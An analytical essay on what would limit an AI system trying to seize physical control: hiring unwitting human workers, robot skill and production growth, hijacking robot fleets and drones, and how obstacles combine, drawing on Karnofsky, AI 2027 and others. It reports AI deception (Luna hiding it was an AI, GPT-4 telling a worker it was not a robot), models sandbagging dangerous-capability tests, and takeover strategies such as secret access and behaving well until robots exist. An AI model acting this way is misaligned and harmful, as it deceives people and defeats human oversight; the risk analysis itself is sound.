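The rent an AI system pays for servers would cover ordinary maintenance. For anything unusual, such as collecting a parcel or moving a server to another building, the system would have to find workers itself. AI agents have recently started hiring people, mostly as an experiment or for publicity.

In April 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine tests, opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, which had $100,000, a company card and internet access. According to The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, sometimes after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, because it predicted that disclosure would put off good candidates. The people it hired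 greet customers and restock shelves, as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes. Another Andon Labs agent recruited a barista for a café in much the same way, according to Fortune (2026).

Luna managed its staff poorly. It lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened. One worker was late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna forgot it had written an attendance policy and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look the policy up. One employee told Pirate Wires (*The First Human Fired by AI*) that it was the easiest job he had ever had. One day when Luna was offline, the person in the shop could not sell two visitors a mug because nobody had authorised the staff to take payments.

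Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model might manage people better. It would still need somebody to sign the lease, employ the workers legally and guarantee their pay, as Andon Labs did for Luna. Luna claimed to have signed the lease itself, but PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* points out that the law required a human notary.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire strangers for single tasks. Its *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. At least 99 were posted through channels meant for software, though a person could have been behind any of them. The median pay was $25, and only 14 required someone to be in a particular place. Tens of thousands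 of people applied, but the clients filled very few of the openings.

The tasks were mostly trivial. One agent's task was to meet its owner outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. An automated system posted seven tasks asking people to phone a public library and report what they learned. Holding a sign in public soon became the typical job, according to Futurism's *Liberation Day*. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days on the site trying to deliver flowers, put up flyers and promote a podcast. He earned nothing, and every task was advertising for an AI company. When he hesitated over the flowers, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

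AI agents may not have done much of this hiring. heise online's *Rent a human* notes that humans wrote some of the requests, and that others were nonsense probably meant as publicity. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, reports that an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit disputed the whole story of autonomous agents hiring people. RentAHuman is therefore good evidence that many people would take a job from a machine, but weak evidence that machines can get much done this way.

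### Workers who don't know the client

Mehta and Deshkumar also found that workers on RentAHuman could not tell what kind of client they had. The site labelled the client as human in 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an agent could split a crime into errands that each look innocent, so the people running them would lack criminal intent. He concludes that fairly simple agents can already commit physical crimes through hired people, without better robots. His paper is a legal argument based on scenarios, and it doesn't describe a case of an agent coordinating such a crime.

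Human plotters have got people to carry out an attack without knowing it, though. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought they were filming a prank for a television show. The men who recruited them had met them in person and paid them to rehearse on strangers.

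A closer parallel to an AI system is a group of North Korean programmers who took remote jobs at more than 300 American companies under false identities. Employers expected them to be in the United States, so they needed someone there. Christina Chapman kept more than 90 of their work laptops in her Arizona home. The scheme brought in about $17 million over three years before the authorities stopped it, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. One helper with a US address was enough to make up for much of the programmers' lack of a physical presence in the country, but she also left payroll, tax and delivery records that investigators could follow.

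Helpers found online are often careless. In March 2024, men working for a Russian group set fire to a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine. The group had recruited their leader over Telegram, and police arrested him about three weeks later. Such recruits are useful to a state that doesn't care what happens to them and that keeps its embassies and army when they are caught. An AI system that needed to stay hidden could lose much more from one arrest.

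Willing supporters would keep working even after learning that their client was an AI. Some of GPT-4o's users campaigned to keep it, so a system might well find sympathisers, but few of them would work in the right trade. Roughly 120,000 Americans install and repair power lines. If one in a thousand of them would knowingly help an AI system, it would have only about 120 helpers across the country.

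### What limits hiring

An agent has to pay its workers, and payments leave records. Krook points out that an agent needs a user's card details or login to use an ordinary hiring site. Cryptocurrency can hide the client's name, but workers still need a way to spend it, and one account paying many strangers is suspicious. Hiring sites could also check more carefully what clients ask for. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on their 303 tasks. The rules flagged 52, and only one of those was harmless. A more careful client could word its requests to avoid such rules.

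Workers may also ask questions. In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker did the job. But the job was tiny, and a researcher had helped GPT-4 use the site. If a stranger asked a worker to drive a van full of servers to an unmarked building, the worker would have far more reason to be suspicious and more to lose by staying silent.

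Skilled work is the hardest to hire people for this way. An electrician who connects a building to a high-voltage supply usually needs a licence, insurance and permission from the power company, and will want to see the site and speak to whoever is responsible for it. Data centres and chip factories check who comes in. An AI client also has to judge the result from photographs and the contractor's word, and Luna couldn't get its shop's logo to look the same twice. A system could hire a reputable contractor through a company a human had set up for it, but the contractor would keep drawings, invoices and inspection reports.

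Each extra worker is another person who might talk. Suppose one job in a thousand leads the worker to tell the police or a journalist. The chance that nobody does is then 90 per cent with 100 jobs, 37 per cent with 1,000, and less than 1 per cent with 5,000. The real rate is unknown, and no study has followed an AI agent trying to direct even a hundred people in secret.

Large groups have occasionally worked without knowing the purpose of their work. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The American government protected the secret with closed towns, wartime censorship and security officers, but Soviet spies still got the plans. An AI system hiring through websites would have none of that protection. One complaint about a strange errand might lead nowhere, but an investigator who traced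 the payment could find everyone else the same account had paid.

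## How close are robots to doing that work?

Robots can weld cars, carry boxes and drive taxis, but no robot in 2026 can do the varied work of an electrician or a repair technician in an unfamiliar building. In a large test published in November, no AI model finished any of the five tasks on a humanoid robot, a general-purpose machine shaped roughly like a person. Manufacturers will probably ship about 50,000 humanoids this year, mostly for entertainment, data collection or research. Shipments are more than doubling every year, so robots may not be scarce for long once they are skilled enough to do this work.

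### Why physical skill has lagged behind

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read as much as a large model does in training. Nobody had kept a comparable record of how people use their hands, so developers have to create one. They often use teleoperation, in which a person remotely steers a robot through a task while a computer records the movements. Generalist AI, an American company, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recorded manual work and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

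The comparison is crude, because an hour of camera images contains far more detail than an hour of reading. But the shortage of data could end quickly once robots are common. A million robots each working 16 hours a day would record 100,000 years of experience in about eight weeks.

Touch is harder to record than movement. A video of someone tightening a screw shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, and a small error in force can strip the thread.

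Mistakes are also harder to recover from in the physical world. A program that fails a test can try again in a fraction of a second, but when a robot drops a glass, someone has to clean it up before the robot can try again. Practice wears out the robot as well. The American company Figure ran humanoid robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina for 11 months and reported afterwards that the forearm had failed more often than any other part.

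Developers cannot speed up a test on a real robot. The number of robots and test sites also limits real-world testing, according to *X2Real* (2026), which presents a set of simulated tests. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) finds that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials at a time. A robot that fails one time in ten would complete 14 trials without a mistake about 23 per cent of the time, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of reliability.

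Testing robots in simulation is much faster than testing them in the real world. *RoboDojo* (2026) runs each of 42 simulated tasks 50 times, and in some of them it varies the lighting, clutter and objects. But simulated objects don't look or behave exactly like real ones, so a robot that does well in simulation may still fail in a real kitchen.

### Can a robot become dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that more data like today's will not be enough. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies train humanoids mainly on camera images, while human dexterity depends on touch. The hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, according to Fortune's account of the essay (2025). Brooks cites an experiment in which a person lit a match in about seven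 seconds, then took about four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed the fingertips.

Brooks also disputes that learning from enough data solves everything. Speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture sound and pictures in a useful form. Nobody has done the same for touch, so developers don't yet know what to record. Brooks's current company sells wheeled robots for warehouses, which gives him a commercial interest, but his argument does not depend on it.

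The developers of robot foundation models, large models trained to control many kinds of robot, are betting that broad experience will make up for much of this. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence as having "emergent capabilities", meaning skills that nobody trained it for directly. In November 2025 the company reported that an earlier model had made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These are the company's own results on tasks it chose, but they do show that a robot with simple grippers and cameras can handle soft, awkward objects for hours.

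Surgery provides better evidence against Brooks. For more than 20 years, surgeons have operated through remote-controlled da Vinci robots, most of which give them almost no sense of touch. They learn to judge force by watching how the tissue moves. But surgeons also have a lifetime of experience touching things, and a nurse stands beside the patient to change the instruments.

Brooks is probably right that today's humanoids won't soon match human hands. This matters less to an AI system that could choose what its robots handle, because it could have new equipment built with parts that a simple gripper can plug in. It could not do that for existing power stations, pipelines and chip factories, which engineers designed for people to maintain. Brooks expects that in 15 years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoids, but he thinks they will look like neither today's machines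 nor humans.

### How reliable are robots in unfamiliar places?

The broadest recent evidence comes from *RoboColosseum* (2026), which tested eight AI models on real robots at 124 sites. Five were specialised models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, and three were general-purpose AI agents. The robots were two types of single arm, a two-armed robot and the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. In each of 5,699 comparisons, two models attempted the same task under the same conditions, and the evaluators did not know which was which.

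All the models struggled to complete tasks reliably. On the G1 robot, none of them finished any of the five tasks, and their average progress ranged from 13.3 to 23.2 per cent. A robot that stopped a fifth of the way through replacing a part in a data centre would probably make the problem worse.

The general-purpose agents did about as well as the specialised models. This suggests that some progress in general AI carries over to robots, so their physical skill might improve faster than the slow collection of robot data would imply. An AI system trying to gain control might therefore not have to wait for robotics companies to develop the necessary software.

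Robots find ordinary places difficult because so many details vary. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* lists camera angle, the wording of instructions, the starting position of objects and the height of the table, among others. Ten such details with five possible settings each give almost ten million combinations. Robots do much better in factories, where most of these details can be fixed in advance. Figure said its humanoids at BMW worked for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 metal parts, but they did the same job throughout.

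Company videos are a poor guide to how much a robot can do alone. They rarely show how many attempts failed, and companies don't usually publish what share of their demonstrations a person controlled. At a Tesla event in October 2024, staff remotely helped the humanoids that served drinks and chatted with guests. A year later, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO, a household humanoid from the company 1X. A person remotely controlled everything she saw it do, and it still took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Since a human was already making the decisions, much of the delay must have come from the robot's body and its controls, and a more intelligent system would have had the same body.

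### What Waymo shows about physical skill at scale

Driving is the physical skill at which AI has advanced furthest outside factories. Waymo found that its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, based on more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. No maker of humanoid robots has nearly as much evidence. Waymo took a long time to gather it, having begun as a Google project in 2009.

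Most of the remaining problems arise in unusual situations. A Waymo car had also tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, before California barred the company's cars from freeways over the construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026, though it says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. By 30 November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

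The cars also depend on people. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. A few people can therefore support many robots on a normal day. But during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars stopped in the street because requests for help at dark traffic lights came in faster than staff could answer them. An AI system that relied on robots after crippling human society would face conditions like these everywhere, without human staff to help.

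Driving is also easier than repair work because a car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a repair robot has to touch them constantly and with the right force. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that AI can become reliable at a physical task, but it gives little indication of how soon robots will be able to mend a pump.

### How many robots are there?

About 5 million industrial robots are in operation worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most are arms that stand in one place and repeat one job. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, including 354,000 in China. IFR (2026) also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped that year, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics.

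*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates robot output by type.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection and security |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
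| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Various, including military |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaning |

Market researchers disagree about how many humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives almost 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee counted over 40,000 from China alone. Some of the gap probably exists because the sources define humanoids differently, for example on whether a humanoid needs legs.

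By Counterpoint's count, manufacturers shipped another 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that this brought the year's total to more than 38,000, and that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth. In August, Counterpoint forecast shipments of more than 50,000 for all of 2026, which now looks likely.

Chinese companies make most humanoid robots. AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000 in 2025, while the American companies Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026). In the first half of 2026, AgiBot and Unitree together had about three quarters of the world market, by Counterpoint's count.

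Few of these robots do the kind of work an AI system would need. Counterpoint found that over 60 per cent went into entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehousing, a total of about 4,000 robots in six months.

### From 50,000 a year to 100 million

If manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, they would have to increase annual output 2,000-fold to reach 100 million, a little more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes each year. That would take about 11 doublings.

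| If output doubles every | Years to reach 1 million a year | Years to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 6 months (the recent trend) | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1 year | 4.3 | 11 |
| 2 years | 8.6 | 22 |

The length of the climb depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting figure. From 20,000 a year it would take 12.3 doublings, and the market researchers' disagreement over the starting figure changes that by about one doubling.

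Denain and Rivière don't expect humanoid output to keep doubling every six months, because it's much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from half a million to a million. They expect reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, to run out first. Motors, cameras and batteries are plentiful, but each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire supply of some types, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach that limit in less than two years.

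Suppliers can raise the limit on production by making more reducers, which are much easier to make than chips. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 construction workers to build them, and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

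Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, causing a sudden, enormous demand for them. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusually good luck. Wartime production supports estimates of this size. American output of fighter planes was growing by 25 per cent a year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it, though building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years.

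An AI system might need far fewer than 100 million robots just to maintain a few data centres and their power supply. It would need many more to replace the people who mine, refine, manufacture and ship everything those sites eventually use up. More than three billion people work worldwide, though a robot that worked 20 hours a day could replace two or three of them.

### What sets the doubling time?

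The forecasts above assume that humans run the factories. Growth could be much faster if robots built more robots under AI direction. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, think this would follow once AI can do most thinking work. In their account, AI systems first direct human workers and make them more productive. Later, robots run entire factories without people, and nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things from individual molecules, may eventually replace those factories.

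The doubling time depends on how quickly the whole system can reproduce itself. Suppose that robots, factories and mines worth $100 billion can make $110 billion worth of new ones each year, while $10 billion worth wears out. The system then doubles in a year. If half its output goes to other uses, such as chips and weapons, it grows by 45 per cent a year and takes almost two years to double.

The doubling time should shorten with experience, because in many industries costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern called Wright's law. As robots become cheaper, the same factories can make more of them. Still, *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical growth will start later and go more slowly than growth in AI software. It estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.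 A new robot also takes longer to build and put to work than a new version of a program.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from ordinary statistics on American industry. He thinks these statistics imply that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, 11 doublings would take until the late 2030s even if full automation began tomorrow.

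The most demanding assumption in this argument is that robot production is "fully automated". Suppose robots can do 90 per cent of the work of making robots, and people have to do the rest. Even if all the workers move to the remaining tenth, output can rise only tenfold, or a little over three doublings. Automating 99 per cent allows a hundredfold rise, which is fewer than seven doublings. The last jobs to be automated are likely to be irregular ones, such as finding out why a machine has jammed, so robots' poor results on unfamiliar tasks are a reason to doubt that such growth could begin soon.

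Raw materials could also slow growth. An industry that doubled every year would soon use up the spare capacity of existing mines, and the International Energy Agency has found that a new mine takes more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Much of that time goes on permits, finance and negotiation, which a government in a hurry could shorten, but digging the mine and building a road to it would still take time.

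Some people think these estimates are too slow. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that an AI could grow biological robots, since a population of fruit flies can double its total mass in one to three days. Living things show that very fast self-copying is physically possible, but nobody knows how to design an animal that builds power stations, and an AI would need many slow experiments to find out.

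An industrial explosion would also be impossible to hide, because it needs land, ore and enormous amounts of electricity. That would not necessarily prevent it, because companies and governments would want the robots for their own reasons, as the race to build data centres already shows. A misaligned system might only have to behave well while people paid to build the robots it would later control.

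### Could an AI take over existing robots?

An AI system that could seize other people's robots would not need to build its own. Robots of the same model usually run the same software, and many receive updates over the internet. Anyone who controlled a manufacturer's update system could reach thousands of machines at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers. AgiBot and Unitree have so much of the market that an intruder would need to break into only those two companies to reach most new humanoids.

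Researchers have found serious security flaws in robots. In September 2025, two researchers disclosed a flaw in several Unitree models, including the G1, that could give an intruder full control of a robot and let that robot infect others nearby. In February 2026, The Verge reported that one man had found he could reach about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners in 24 countries, made by the Chinese company DJI. Manufacturers can fix individual flaws, but these cases suggest that they have not made security a high priority.

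Keeping a stolen fleet running would be much harder. A G1 works for about two hours on a battery, which somebody then usually has to charge or replace. The Chinese company UBTECH makes a humanoid that changes its own battery, but it needs a charging station that still has electricity. Owners can press an emergency stop, switch off the power or shut the robot in a room. A G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, so two adults could carry it away once it stopped.

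The 5 million industrial robots would be even less useful to a hijacker. An arm bolted to the floor of a car factory could damage the cars or injure somebody nearby, but it can't move from its spot. Many factory robots also have no direct connection to the internet.

An AI system that had hacked into robots and was willing to wait would do better to leave them at their normal jobs and keep its access secret. Today that would give it little beyond thousands of cameras inside homes and factories. Secret access would matter more if robots were repairing power lines and stocking hospitals, because owners who switched them all off would then hurt themselves more than the intruder.

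### Armed drones and military robots

An attack drone needs much less skill than a repair robot, because it only has to fly to its target and explode. Militaries have far more drones than humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière report that production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, began in workshops rather than proper factories and grew to over 2 million a year in response to the war in Ukraine. Ukraine put its own production capacity at about 4 million drones of all kinds in 2025.

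People still make most of the decisions. A pilot usually finds the target and flies the drone most of the way. In some models, software takes over for the last few hundred metres, when jamming often cuts the radio link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The software improves only this last part of the job, during which a human can no longer intervene.

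Before a small attack drone can be used, people have to carry it to within range of a target, charge its battery and attach the explosive. Most of these drones fly for less than half an hour. An AI system that hijacked an army's stock of them would mainly get unarmed drones in storage. Ground robots have similar limits. Ukrainian units have attacked Russian positions with robots alone, but large crews controlled those robots from behind the lines. Most ground robots carry supplies or wounded soldiers.

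A small number of drones can still do great damage if people put them in the right place. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airbases with 117 drones launched from lorries parked nearby. The attack took about 18 months to prepare and relied on people to smuggle in the parts, assemble the drones and find drivers. An AI system would have to find helpers to do the same, which would risk discovery.

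Drones are likely to become less dependent on crews. Armies want one soldier to control many drones, and jamming gives them a strong reason to let software decide what a drone does when its link fails. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

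A single command could set stricter security rules than a dozen separate programmes would. But if it also put most of the drones on the same software, one intrusion could affect far more of them. Autonomous weapons matter to a plotter mainly because they don't refuse orders as soldiers can, so the number of drones an army owns is less important than how many could launch, attack and recharge without a crew. Companies already sell boxes from which a surveillance drone can take off, land and recharge with nobody present. Armed versions that could also reload themselves would remove much of the protection that crews now provide, though someone would still have to deliver the ammunition.

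## Do the obstacles add up, or does overcoming one weaken the rest?

Suppose each of four obstacles would independently stop half of an AI system's attempts to gain control. The system would have a 6 per cent chance of success if it had to overcome all four, but a 94 per cent chance if overcoming any one were enough. People who agree about each obstacle can therefore still disagree widely about the danger. Overcoming one obstacle probably weakens several others, because the same abilities help with most of them and because money, access and human helpers can partly replace each other. But almost every such exchange leaves records, and physical work stays slow even when the rest of the plan is going well.

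### Four hurdles and one hidden factor

A conjunctive plan works only if every step succeeds. For example, a system might have to break into a network, recruit helpers, take charge of an institution and get physical work done, with a 50 per cent chance of managing each. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the whole plan has about a 6 per cent chance (0.5⁴) of succeeding.

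The calculation changes if one hidden factor, such as the system's true ability, affects all four steps. In this example, the factor is favourable half the time, giving the system a 90 per cent chance at each step, and unfavourable the other half, giving it a 10 per cent chance. Each step viewed alone still has a 50 per cent chance of success, but the chance of completing all four is now (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) ÷ 2, or 33 per cent.

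A disjunctive plan needs only one of several routes to work. With four independent routes, the system has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding. The hidden factor lowers this to 67 per cent because it also makes the routes tend to fail together.

| What the system needs | Independent hurdles | One hidden factor |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 6% | 33% |
| One of the first two and one of the last two | 56% | 51% |
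| Any one of the four | 94% | 67% |

Detailed scenarios usually look like the middle row, where the system can get in by hacking or persuasion and can then act through an institution or with robots. If the hurdles are independent, a second option at each of the two stages raises the chance of success from 25 to 56 per cent. With the hidden factor, it raises the chance only from 41 to 51 per cent, because a system that fails at one option will probably fail at the other.

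The hidden factor also affects how much people can learn from one success. If the hurdles are independent, clearing the first leaves the chance of clearing the second at 50 per cent, but with the hidden factor that chance rises to 82 per cent. So when OpenAI's newest models took over AISI's hardest test network in every completed run, anyone who believed in such a factor had reason to be less confident that the other obstacles would hold.

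### What would make the hurdles move together?

General ability is the most likely hidden factor. Planning a long task, remembering what has already failed and guessing what other people know all help with hacking, fraud and running a company, and a single new model can be better at all these skills.

The 2026 tests only partly fit this picture. AI systems improved much faster at hacking than at evading detection, and they remained poor at physical tasks, although general-purpose AI agents controlled robots about as well as specialised models did.

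Several obstacles can also fail at once if they share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. If a bank, a ministry and a power company all buy AI from one developer, a single hidden flaw could remove all three as obstacles.

However, overcoming one obstacle can make the next one harder, which is the main reason to doubt that early successes would simply build on each other. If a system's break-in alerts defenders, and they cut its chance at each of the other three steps from 50 to 25 per cent, its overall chance of completing the plan falls below 1 per cent.

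Estimates of how hard the obstacles are can all be wrong in the same direction, even if the obstacles are independent. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that high scores would bring restrictions. A model that did this consistently would make every obstacle that depends on skill look harder to overcome than it is. Tests without human defenders make obstacles look easier to overcome than they are.

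### Trading one kind of power for another

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects AI systems to combine methods as opportunities arise. His 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, describes systems that deceive their owners long enough to recruit a few human allies, then threaten powerful people to gain control of some military resources.

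Several exchanges of this kind are already plausible. Money buys labour, and at RentAHuman's median pay of $25, a million dollars would cover 40,000 errands. Access to somebody's email shows who approves payments and whose requests that person never questions, which makes impersonation much easier. An AI in a trusted position may not need to hack at all.

Some other obstacles can't be removed with money. In 2026, nobody makes a robot that can repair an unfamiliar pump. A rich customer can pay to have its chips made ahead of other orders, but they still take about three months to make.

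Exchanges also make secrecy harder to keep, because each extra helper might talk. A system could reduce this risk by hiring fewer people for longer, but then it would depend more on each of them.

A system that used one resource to get all the others could also lose them together. If a court froze its main account, it would be unable to pay for its servers or its helpers. States survive such losses better. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but Russia kept fighting because it already had territory, factories and an army. An AI system that had only accounts and rented servers would have much less left if its accounts were frozen.

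### Could numbers alone be enough?

Karnofsky argues mainly that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, because there could be so many of them. He imagines a system that can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely. Training it takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

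The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power given by the central estimate in the forecast he was using. At the central estimate, the computing power used for the same training run would be enough for about 30 million copies. However, he notes that using the forecast's central figures throughout would give more copies than his own total, because training would then take far more computing power.

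A newer estimate is close to his. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies would do as much thinking as 30 to 300 million people. Amodei adds that the copies might have to wait for the physical world, or for other software, to respond.

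Large numbers of AI copies would solve a shortage of skilled labour, but the copies would start on computers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky accepts this and takes it more seriously than any other obstacle. He argues that the AI systems would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might rent one for them, or the systems might secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. Once they have a headquarters, he expects money, research and weapons to follow.

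He supports this with the calculation and a comparison with revolutions, but he does not test whether so many copies could stay hidden. METR found in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies could not make a rogue deployment robust, which suggests that he was right to see the headquarters as a serious difficulty.

Karnofsky thinks limiting the number of AI systems would not necessarily help, because a single escaped system would find plenty of hardware and few competitors for it. He describes this situation with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In 2026, however, AI companies want nearly every suitable chip, so an escaped system would have to outbid them or steal from them.

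Karnofsky also assumes that the AI systems cooperate with each other against people. If they do, a balance of power between companies or countries gives no protection, because only the combined strength of the AI systems relative to humans matters. Every obstacle that relies on AI defenders would then fail at the same time. But there is hardly any evidence that models from rival developers would conspire with each other.

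### Scenarios in which AI wins

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no practical obstacle would stop a superintelligence for long. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare a conflict with one to chess against a far better player, who will predictably win even though nobody can predict the moves.

They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which copies itself out of its developer's control, gathers money and helpers, and keeps people alive while it still needs their labour. It releases a disease that makes the survivors more dependent on AI, and eventually builds machines to replace them. Physical work is the obstacle that delays Sable longest.

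The chess comparison assumes both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster without a queen and both rooks can lose to a competent amateur. The dispute about obstacles is largely about how great a disadvantage the AI system would start with, and the comparison cannot settle that.

In a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Aaronson suspected that the book's story overlooked practical bottlenecks. He most doubted the part where the AI, already running across the internet and with its own robot factories, releases self-replicating nanotechnology. One of his readers objected that the book places a future AI in a world much like today's, and compared this to predicting an asteroid impact a century from now while assuming that nobody gets any better at deflecting asteroids.

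*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relies less on new physics. An American company automates its own research, and a misaligned model helps design its successor. The government keeps deploying the system because it fears falling behind China. People then give the system special economic zones, where it is building about a million robots a month in 2028. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, the system kills nearly everyone in 2030, once robots can do people's work.

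In this account, people remove most of the obstacles themselves. The physical build-out is harder to believe. The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year, above the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030. The superintelligent managers it assumes might do better, but they would still need factories, gears and ore.

In late 2025 the team behind the scenario moved its estimates for full automation of programming several years later, to around 2030 or beyond. Progress since then has been closer to the original scenario, which had AI tripling the speed of research at the leading company in January 2027. METR estimated that AI was roughly doubling research speed at Anthropic in October 2026. Later dates would give people more time to prepare, but they don't make any one step easier or harder.

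Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defences could improve as well. His example is airborne disease. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling people they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, so a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 others would reach fewer than one on average and die out.

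The effects of these defences multiply only if people put all of them in place, and a government that was slow to clean the air would probably be slow with the rest. So gaps in the defences can occur together, just as an attacker who overcomes one obstacle is more likely to overcome the others.

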